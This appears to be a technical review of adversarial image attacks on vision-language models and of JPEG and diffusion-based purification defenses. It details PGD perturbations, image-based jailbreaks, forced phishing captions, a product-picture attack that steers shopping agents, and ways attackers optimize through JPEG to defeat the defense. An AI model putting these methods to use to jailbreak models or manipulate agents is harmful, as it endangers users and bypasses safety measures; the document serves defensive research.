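# Purifying adversarial images for vision-language models with diffusion models and compression

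## How a perturbed image attacks a vision-language model

Adversarial purification defends a machine-learning model by cleaning its inputs, without changing the model. For a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text, the purifier transforms every image before the model receives it. This is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes that an attacker has computed to alter the model's output while leaving the picture recognizable. Some purifiers compress the image with JPEG. Others add random noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images from noise step by step.

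Image classifiers had this weakness before VLMs existed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces a well-known example from 2015, in which a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. A VLM outputs free text, so an attacker can aim for much more than a wrong label.

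### From pixels to words

LLaVA, an open model that researchers in this field attack often, has three parts. The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. A projection layer then maps those vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. Finally the language model reads the image vectors and the user's words as one sequence, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write this as

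$$y = \theta_{dec}\left(\theta_{enc}^{T}(p) \oplus \theta_{enc}^{I}(x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the image, $p$ the text prompt, $\theta_{enc}^{I}$ and $\theta_{enc}^{T}$ the image and text encoders, $\theta_{dec}$ the language model and $y$ the answer. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two sets of vectors end to end. Some VLMs differ here. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision brings the image in through extra layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model, but the image still feeds the computation that produces each word.

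The image vectors therefore work like part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe their perturbed images as "soft prompts", prompts made of freely adjustable numbers instead of words. They used one to make LLaVA answer in Spanish or French, although it did not follow the same instruction in plain text.

To find a useful perturbation the attacker needs a number to push up or down. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the same loss that developers minimize when they train a VLM:

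$$\mathcal{L}(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of some answer $y$. The higher the probability the model gives that answer, the smaller the loss. Every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable, so one backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which tells the attacker how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the pixels while holding the model's weights fixed, whereas developers use gradients to adjust the weights.

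An attacker can't follow such a slope through text, because swapping one word for another is a discrete change. Text also offers fewer possibilities to search. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) count about $10^{362507}$ possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, each of which fills 32 token positions in the open model MiniGPT-4, but only about $10^{128}$ texts of that length. When they optimized the same objective with both kinds of attack, the text attack used roughly 12 times the computation and still ended with a worse loss than an image attack under a tight limit on pixel changes. They don't claim this always holds, since better text search may narrow the gap.

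### Projected gradient descent and the budget

The budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers write budgets as fractions such as 16/255. The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test for image classifiers. It repeats one update:

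$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. With the plus sign, the attack raises the loss of a correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular answer uses a minus sign to lower that answer's loss.

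If a pixel has a red value of 120 and the attack has a budget of 16/255, the value can end anywhere from 104 to 136. With a step of 2/255 and a gradient that stays positive, the value rises by 2 at each step, regardless of the gradient's size, and reaches 136 after eight steps. A ninth step would give 138, so the projection sets it back to 136. If the gradient later turns negative, as it may once the other pixels have changed, the value falls again. A red value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255, because the attack also clips each value to the range an image can hold.

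A shift of 16 is about 6% of the brightness range and would do nothing on one pixel. But a 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, and small shifts add up when they all favor the same outcome.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation the budget allows by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, however, and on VLMs the attack's success depends heavily on its settings. At 16/255, Fox and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, only from 87.4% to 76.8%. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues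 (2025) lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on the same benchmark from 74.5% to zero at 4/255.

The attacks differ more than the model sizes do. Fox and colleagues ran 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget, with a loss that, as written, contains no correct answer. They marked an answer right if it contained a reference answer or a reference answer contained it. Fu and colleagues ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size. They pushed the model away from several correct answers at once, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The weaker attack would have left little damage for a defense to repair.

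### What the attacker is after

The attacker's simplest goal is to make the model answer incorrectly. The attacker raises the loss of the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) applies this attack to OpenFlamingo, another open VLM, and shows examples of fluent captions that describe no part of the picture.

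Forcing a chosen caption takes more precision, since the attacker must lower the loss of one exact sentence. Schlarmann and Hein reached a 100% success rate at a budget of 4/255 with the target "Please reset your password", which could plausibly open a phishing scheme. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps per attack against a standard LLaVA and came close to 100%. The victim is an ordinary user who asks about an image from a website or a message. A fixed sentence that ignores the question may make that user suspicious, so Zhang and colleagues trained perturbations on many question-and-answer pairs. Given one of their images, the model still answers the user's question, for instance about a stock chart, but with a slant the attacker chose.

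In jailbreaking, getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, the user is normally the attacker. The attack by Qi and colleagues is the one that studies of purification return to most. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and searched for a single image that makes all of them likely:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$$

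$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images within the budget. The search started from a photograph of a panda and ran 5,000 PGD steps, each on a batch of eight sentences. The formula contains no harmful request. After the search, the researchers paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and judged by hand whether the model had complied. They also ran 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs.

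| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice toward humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Perturbed, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Perturbed, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Perturbed, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 67.2 |
| No limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |

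Surprisingly, the image raised the figures for disinformation and instructions for crimes (second and third columns), although the 66 sentences contain neither. Qi and colleagues explain this by analogy with prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen language model to a task by optimizing its prompt on a few examples. In their explanation, the image adapts the model to a general "jailbroken mode", with the 66 sentences as the examples.

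MiniGPT-4 was also lenient even without an attack, complying with about half of the violence requests when they came with a harmless picture. A larger perturbation budget did not always increase harmful compliance, though every image allowed at 32/255 is also allowed at 64/255. The attack minimizes the loss on its 66 sentences, which is only loosely related to harmful compliance.

A jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the change to the image, so for jailbreaks the limit on its size is more a laboratory convention than a real constraint. An attacker can also jailbreak a model without a perturbation, by writing the harmful text visibly into the picture.

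### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It is easy to measure for a forced caption, which either appears or does not, but jailbreak responses have to be judged. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) count a success whenever an automatic classifier scores the response above 0.5 on any of its toxicity attributes. By that rule, MiniGPT-4 has a success rate of 34.8% with a clean image and no attack, so the useful figure is the rise above that baseline. Unoptimized random noise raised the rate to 44.1%, which is a problem for any defense that works by adding noise.

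Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs with the defense running, measured for a particular attack and perturbation budget. The clean accuracy drop is how much the defense lowers accuracy on unattacked images, in percentage points. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly without a purifier and 70% with one, the drop is 5 points. Most images that reach a deployed model are presumably harmless, so this drop would affect users far more often than attacks would.

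An image has no single correct caption, so researchers score captions with CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), which compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It counts shared words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "teddy bear" adds more to the score than "a picture of". Good captions often score above 100, since CIDEr is not a percentage. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, Fu and colleagues measured 115.5 for an undefended LLaVA on clean images, 4.0 under attack at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255.

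### What the attacker knows

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes it also works on the target. The jailbreak image that Qi and colleagues computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model. On a version of LLaVA with a more strictly aligned language model, the same image raised the share only from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image computed directly on that model raised it to 52.3%.

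Transfer can work much better when the goal is a false description. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three open CLIP models as stand-ins. At each step they cropped a random part of the image, resized it, and moved its vectors toward those of a target picture. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, whose weights are not public.

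A grey-box attacker knows the model, including its gradients, but not the purifier. Most published purification results assume this attacker, though the names vary. Malik and colleagues call the setting "black-box", a term other authors reserve for attackers who cannot see inside the model at all. The setting is realistic for a company that runs an open-weight model behind a private purifier. However, the protection may then depend on keeping the purifier secret, and Fox and colleagues repeat the standard warning against security through obscurity.

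An attacker with full knowledge of the model and the purifier can design a perturbation to survive purification, which is called an adaptive attack. Attacking a diffusion purifier this way takes special techniques, because the purifier is random and the attacker has to differentiate through a long series of denoising steps.

### What purification promises

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers retrain the model, or at least its vision encoder, on perturbed images. Qi and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive at the scale of large language models. It can also give little protection. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the better of two retrained encoders raised LLaVA's COCO score under attack at 4/255 from 3.1 to 40.9, but lowered its clean score from 115.5 to 102.4. Malik and colleagues got better results by starting from an encoder trained on perturbed images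 throughout its web-scale pretraining. When they applied adversarial training to an ordinary LLaVA, however, average caption scores on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced caption scores to zero.

A purifier can sit in front of any VLM without access to its weights or examples of the attack. It works only if the perturbation is more fragile than the picture, so that some amount of noise or compression destroys the perturbation without ruining the picture.

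Malik and colleagues tested that assumption on LLaVA by adding random noise to clean and attacked images and measuring how the encoder's output vectors changed. The vectors of attacked images moved much further than those of clean ones, and they moved toward the vectors of the unattacked originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical direction, rose from 0.53 to 0.71. This partial recovery was enough to raise answering performance from near zero to roughly the level of adversarially trained models. The gain held against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the attack over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive attacker.

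The perturbations are probably fragile because ordinary PGD fits them to one exact set of pixels, and its loss doesn't reward them for surviving noise or compression. An attacker who knows about the purifier can add that reward to the loss.

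## Compressing the image with JPEG before the model sees it

The simplest purifier is JPEG compression, which almost every computer can already do. The defender decodes the incoming image, saves it again as a JPEG at a chosen quality between 1 and 100, decodes that file and gives the resulting pixels to the model. An upload that is already a JPEG, as many are, isn't protected by its format alone, because an attacker can check that the perturbation works in the exact file before sending it.

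### How JPEG discards detail

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, and two color values. People see fine detail much better in brightness than in color, so most encoders then average the color values over two-by-two blocks of pixels. If an attack has pushed neighboring pixels toward different colors, this averaging cancels part of that change, whatever the quality setting.

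Next, the encoder cuts each of the three channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform describes a block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard:

$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the value at column $x$ and row $y$, minus 128. $u$ and $v$ set the pattern's horizontal and vertical frequencies, and the coefficient $F(u,v)$ measures how much of that pattern the block contains. The factor $C$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ at 0 and 1 everywhere else. This step loses no information, since the inverse transform returns the original block.

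The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides every coefficient by a step size $q$ from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by $q$ again:

$$\hat{F}(u,v) = q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right)$$

The table generally has larger steps for finer patterns, where people notice errors less, and a lower quality setting enlarges all the steps. At quality 75, common software uses steps from 5 to 61 for brightness. One fairly fine pattern has a step of 5 at quality 95, 10 at quality 90, 26 at quality 75 and 51 at quality 50.

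Suppose the coefficient of that pattern is 52. At quality 75, the encoder divides it by 26 and stores 2, and the decoder returns 52. If an attack raises the coefficient to 61, the division gives about 2.35, which also rounds to 2, so the decoder returns 52 and the attacker's change is gone. But if the attack raises it to 66, the division gives about 2.54, which rounds to 3, and the decoder returns 78. JPEG has then enlarged a change of 14 to 26. Even a change of 2 can grow to 26 when a coefficient starts close to a rounding boundary, since 64 decodes to 52 and 66 decodes to 78.

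JPEG rounding shrinks perturbations on average because most blocks of a photograph contain little fine detail, so most of their fine-pattern coefficients lie near zero. With a step of 26, coefficients between −13 and 13 all become zero. Blocks with sharp edges, such as those of printed letters, are an exception because they contain more fine detail. If coefficients were spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, rounding would not shrink a perturbation on average. A shift of 5 would move a coefficient across a boundary about one time in five, and each crossing would change the decoded value by 26, so the average change would still be 5.

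By the same arithmetic, the protection depends on the attacker's budget. If every pixel in a block randomly gets brighter or darker by 8, each coefficient typically changes by about 8. About 10% of the coefficients that started at zero and have a step of 26 would then survive rounding. If the pixels change by 16, about 42% survive. At quality 90, the step for the same pattern is 10, and about 53% survive even when the pixels change by only 8. Real perturbations aren't random, however, and an attack can put its changes into coarse patterns, which have much smaller steps.

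Bit-depth reduction is simpler than JPEG because it rounds the pixel values directly. With 4 bits per color instead of 8, each value must be one of 16 levels spaced 17 apart. Red values from 111 to 127 all become 119, but 128 becomes 136. A perturbation of up to 16/255 can therefore move any pixel value to a neighboring level. Coarser levels would make this harder, but they produce visible bands in smooth skies. Pixel values in photographs also don't cluster around one level the way JPEG's fine-pattern coefficients cluster around zero, so rounding mostly scatters a perturbation and does little to shrink it. The method suits images whose pixels are nearly all black or white, because those values are far from any rounding boundary.

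### Early tests on image classifiers

Researchers had tried JPEG against adversarial images before 2017, but one of those studies tested only quality 75. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) varied the quality systematically. They attacked small classifiers of everyday photographs and of German traffic signs, and counted how many previously correct labels each attack still changed after compression. Stronger compression undid more of the damage up to a point, but then the errors rose again, probably because the compression artifacts confused the classifiers.

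One of the attacks Das and colleagues tested was DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips a label. On the photographs, most of the improvement against it came at quality 100, where rounding discards very little. They suspect that DeepFool changes color more than brightness, which would make it vulnerable to JPEG's averaging of color values.

They also retrained the classifiers on compressed images to adapt them to the artifacts. A year later, the same group combined this retraining with random compression in *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018). SHIELD randomly picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each 8-by-8 block, so an attacker can't predict the exact compression. Several classifiers, each retrained at a different quality, then label the compressed image together.

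The researchers tested plain JPEG and SHIELD against grey-box attackers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Two attacks that look for minimal changes, including DeepFool, reduced accuracy to around 10%. Plain JPEG reversed up to 98% of DeepFool's damage, and SHIELD up to 94%. But against attacks with a fixed budget of up to 8/255, SHIELD recovered more accuracy than JPEG did at any single quality setting.

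Minimal-change attacks are easy for a purifier to undo because they stop as soon as the label flips, so a small further change to the image can flip it back. Retraining several copies of the model would also give up the main advantage of purification for a VLM, which is that the model doesn't need retraining. Researchers who study multimodal models have mostly tested plain JPEG compression on images given to an unchanged model.

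### Which attacks on multimodal models fade

JPEG compression had one of its largest effects on an attack against encoders. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which map images, sounds and text into a shared space of vectors. They assigned a random label to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, then perturbed each photograph within 16/255 until its vector lay close to the label's vector. Without a defense, both systems matched every photograph to the attacker's label. After JPEG compression, ImageBind did so for 5% of the photographs and AudioCLIP for 27%.

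On ImageBind, compression cut the average cosine similarity between the photograph and the attacker's label from 0.77 to 0.17. Ordinary photographs and their correct labels have a similarity of about 0.29. After compression, the model therefore usually stopped matching the photograph to the attacker's label, but these figures don't show whether it chose the correct label instead.

Attacks that steer a VLM's tone can be just as fragile. At a budget of 32/255, Zhang and colleagues trained images that made MiniGPT-4 answer questions in a positive tone 44% of the time, compared with 18% for clean images. JPEG lowered the rate to 23%. For a negative tone, it cut the rate from 33% to 10%, below the 16% for clean images. When they put the perturbation into a visible patch instead, the rate of positive answers barely fell, from 54% before compression to 52% after. The patch probably survives because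 its changes are large compared with JPEG's rounding steps, but a person would notice it.

For jailbreaks, the effect of JPEG compression depends on the attacker's training objective as well as on the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, compared two objectives at a budget of 32/255. In the first, the kind Qi and colleagues used, the image makes the model continue sentences that are already toxic. In the second, Kim and colleagues' own benign-to-toxic objective, the attacker gives the model a harmless opening such as "Humans need" and optimizes the image to make a toxic word come next. Their final attack mixes the two.

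Both attacks were tested with gentle JPEG compression, at qualities 95 and 90. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated unsafe. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests.

| Model and prompts | Clean image | Continuation, no JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Benign-to-toxic, no JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
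| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | 16.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | 39.2 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, RealToxicityPrompts | 12.9 | 35.5 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 40.5 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | 62.1 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 60.8 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | 56.3 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| InstructBLIP, RealToxicityPrompts | 23.0 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 49.6 | 41.8 | 38.3 |

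On LLaVA-1.5, compression reduced the rate of unsafe responses under the continuation attack almost to the rate for clean images. Kim and colleagues say the same of InstructBLIP, but their figures only partly support this. At JPEG quality 90, the attack still raised the rate above that for a clean image by about 10 points on HarmBench and about 8 on RealToxicityPrompts.

The benign-to-toxic attack still caused more harm after compression, partly because it had caused more to begin with. On HarmBench, it raised LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate by 36 points without JPEG and by 10 points with JPEG at quality 90, so compression removed nearly three quarters of its effect. In two other tests, RealToxicityPrompts on LLaVA-1.5 and AdvBench on InstructBLIP, the rate after compression was within 4 points of the clean-image rate.

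Mild compression sometimes made an attack worse. When the researchers scored InstructBLIP's answers to AdvBench with another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, the continuation attack produced toxic text in 7.8% of cases without JPEG, 17.9% at quality 95 and 1.7% at quality 90. On JailbreakBench, a third set of harmful requests, the figures were 7.7%, 21.7% and 4.3%. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Rounding may be part of the reason, since it can enlarge individual changes. But mild compression may also have only shifted the answers from one kind of harm to another, since Llama Guard's ratings did not rise in the same way.

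### Which attacks survive

The same group had earlier built an attack that JPEG barely affects on some models. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) computed a single perturbation that disrupts a model's answers about almost any image. They optimized it on 200,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, using only the vision encoder. In the encoder's middle layers, the perturbation distorts the value vectors, which carry content from one image patch to others.

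They counted a success when the model's caption for the perturbed image differed enough in meaning from its caption for the original. At quality 90, the success rate fell from 95.3% to 49.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 96.7% to 52.0% on the original LLaVA. On three models with other vision encoders it stayed high:

| Model | No JPEG | Quality 90 | Two captions of the same clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
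| InstructBLIP | 99.1 | 88.9 | 6.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 97.7 | 90.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98.7 | 94.2 | 24.8 |

Two captions can differ by that standard without any attack, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The last column shows how often this happens with uncompressed images. JPEG may itself change some captions, so the figures at quality 90 could slightly overstate how much of the attack survived. Still, the large difference between encoders suggests that a quality setting that protects one VLM may do little for another.

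Attacks that transfer between models can also survive JPEG compression. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) presents an attack that makes a model describe a target picture chosen by the attacker. JPEG reduced its average success rate on open models from 88.6% to 70.1%. Image changes that work on several encoders at once probably depend less on exact pixel values.

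At the other extreme, JPEG removed most of the effect of an attack on agents that use a computer by looking at screenshots. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, imagine a seller who controls one product picture in an online shop and wants a customer's shopping agent to choose that product. They perturbed the picture within 8/255 to concentrate the model's attention on it. Each test page showed five products, and they tried the attacked picture in all five positions among different competitors. The agent built on Qwen3-VL chose the product 93.3% of the time, up from 19.5% with the clean picture. JPEG at quality 90 reduced this to 26.3%, and at quality 75 to 21.6%.

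JPEG compression at quality 90 nearly eliminated the product-picture attack on one Qwen model, but the universal perturbation still worked after the same compression on another. The universal perturbation had twice the budget and covered the whole image, while the product picture filled 6.7% of the screen. The product picture also had to produce one particular choice, whereas any change to the answer was enough for the universal perturbation.

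Seip and Hein also tested other changes to the image, and the results show that a change's pattern matters more than its size. Darkening every pixel by 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, almost twice the attacker's budget of 8, left the attack on Qwen3-VL at 89.3%. A uniform shift changes only the average brightness of each block and leaves the differences between pixels intact. JPEG disturbs those differences, and at quality 75 it changed the most affected pixel by about 101.

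### Attackers who optimize through JPEG

All these attackers computed their perturbations without accounting for JPEG. To include it in the optimization, an attacker needs a gradient for every step of the compression. Color conversion, the cosine transform and division by the step size are differentiable, but the output of rounding stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. In *SHIELD*, Das and colleagues counted this as an advantage of the defense.

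But an attacker doesn't need the exact gradient of JPEG. Researchers have published approximations that replace JPEG's staircase-shaped rounding function with a smooth curve close to it. The attacker optimizes the image through the approximation, then tests the result with real JPEG compression.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues used such an approximation to attack ImageBind and AudioCLIP. After real JPEG compression, their new images succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP, up from 5% and 27%. The same images succeeded 72% and 98% of the time without JPEG, so an attacker could use them without knowing whether the defense was running. However, on ImageBind, the average similarity between the compressed photograph and the attacker's label was 0.40, about half of what the ordinary attack reached without a defense, though still higher than the 0.29 between an ordinary photograph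 and its correct label.

A defender can also use JPEG to detect attacks by comparing an image's vector before and after compression. On ImageBind, the average similarity between the two vectors was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.23 for standard adversarial images, a gap wide enough to flag many attacks. For adversarial images optimized through JPEG, the average was 0.73, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary photographs.

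Seip and Hein repeated their shopping attack with a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 75, the setting the defender used. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent chose the attacker's product.

| Model | Clean picture | Attack, no JPEG | Attack, JPEG | Attack optimized through JPEG, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
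| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

The attack regained 46% of its original effect on Qwen3-VL but only 17% on GLM-4.6V, measured from the clean-picture rate, so JPEG still made this attacker's task harder. These figures are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, since a longer search or a better approximation might recover more. The attack on ImageBind and AudioCLIP probably recovered so much more because it had twice the budget and could alter the entire image.

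Robot-control models show a similar partial recovery. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch that makes a robot fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. In simulated tests, JPEG at quality 50 to 60 or below largely blocked the patch in three of four groups of tasks. At quality 50, optimizing the patch through JPEG raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

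A defender can respond by choosing the JPEG quality at random, as SHIELD does, but an attacker can optimize over a range of qualities too. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and Seip and Hein warn that this may first hurt agents that must read small text. An attacker can also test images in advance. For example, a seller with a copy of the open model can compress several product pictures, test each one, and upload only one whose attack still works.

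## Purifying the image with a diffusion model

JPEG discards detail by the same rule for every image. A diffusion model has learned from many images what pictures tend to look like, so a purifier built on one can cover fine detail with noise and then generate plausible new detail in its place.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The forward half of diffusion needs no learning. It turns an image into pure noise as a time $t$ runs from 0 to 1. With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy image at time $t$ is

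$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ holds an independent random number for every color value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0, the picture fades and the noise grows. A noise schedule $\beta$ sets the pace:

$$\alpha(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\right), \qquad \beta(s) = 0.1 + 19.9\,s$$

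This common schedule rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, and Fu and colleagues use it for VLMs. At $t = 1$ the image is multiplied by 0.007, so almost none of it remains.

Turning noise back into a picture requires a neural network. To train it, developers take a clean image, pick a random $t$, add the noise $\epsilon$, and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy image. They adjust the network to reduce the squared error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x(t),t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best estimate is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. To estimate this average well, the network must learn what pictures usually look like.

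The noise estimate also gives the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the probability distribution of noisy images at time $t$. The score is the direction in which a small change makes the noisy image more probable fastest. The network's version of it is

$$s_\theta(x,t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}$$

so subtracting the estimated noise moves an image toward more probable ones. To generate a new image, the reverse process starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes many small steps of length $\Delta$ back to 0:

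$$x(t-\Delta) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\,\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

The $x(t)$ inside the brackets reverses the fading, and the score removes noise. The last term adds a little fresh random noise $z$, so the same starting point leads to a slightly different image each time.

### DiffPure, step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turns this generator into a purifier called DiffPure. DiffPure starts from the suspect image instead of pure noise, adds noise for only a small part of the full noising process, and then removes it.

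1. Take a diffusion model that someone has already trained on similar images. Resize the suspect image to the resolution the model works at, and rescale its pixel values to run from −1 to 1.
2. Choose a noise level $t^*$, for example 0.15 for ImageNet photographs.
3. Draw random noise and compute $x(t^*)$ with the forward formula. This is a single calculation, however large $t^*$ is.
4. Run the network on the current image, take one reverse step of length 0.001, and lower $t$ by 0.001.
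5. Repeat step 4 until $t$ reaches 0. From 0.15 this takes 150 steps.
6. Convert the result back to ordinary pixel values and give it to the classifier or VLM.

The diffusion model has to suit the images. Nie and colleagues used one model for tiny photographs, another for ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels and a third for faces. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* that a model trained on natural scenes can distort a face, and that VLMs also have to read charts and documents. They add that a fixed output size fits poorly with newer VLMs such as Qwen2.5-VL, which accept images at varying resolutions.

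### How large the noise is

The forward formula scales down the picture's pixel values as well as adding noise, so the noise has to be divided by the same scaling factor before it is compared with a perturbation. The result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. Multiplying by 127.5 converts this to the 0-to-255 scale.

For $t = 0.15$, the integral of the schedule is 0.1 × 0.15 + 9.95 × 0.15², or 0.239, so $\alpha$ is 0.787 and the relative noise is 0.519, which is 66 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last two columns of the table show the largest change allowed under each of two attack budgets, divided by the noise.

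| Noise level $t$ | Factor on the picture | Relative noise (0 to 255) | Perturbation of 16 ÷ noise | Perturbation of 64 ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 22 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 33 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 43 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 66 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

At 0.075, the noise is twice as large as the largest change a budget of 16/255 allows. Qi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64/255 in some of their jailbreak images, and the noise doesn't reach that size until 0.15. At that level, about a third of all color values have moved by more than 66.

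### Why the perturbation should disappear

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why diffusion can purify an adversarial image. The added noise drowns out the perturbation, and the reverse process moves the image toward natural images, because the network was trained only on those.

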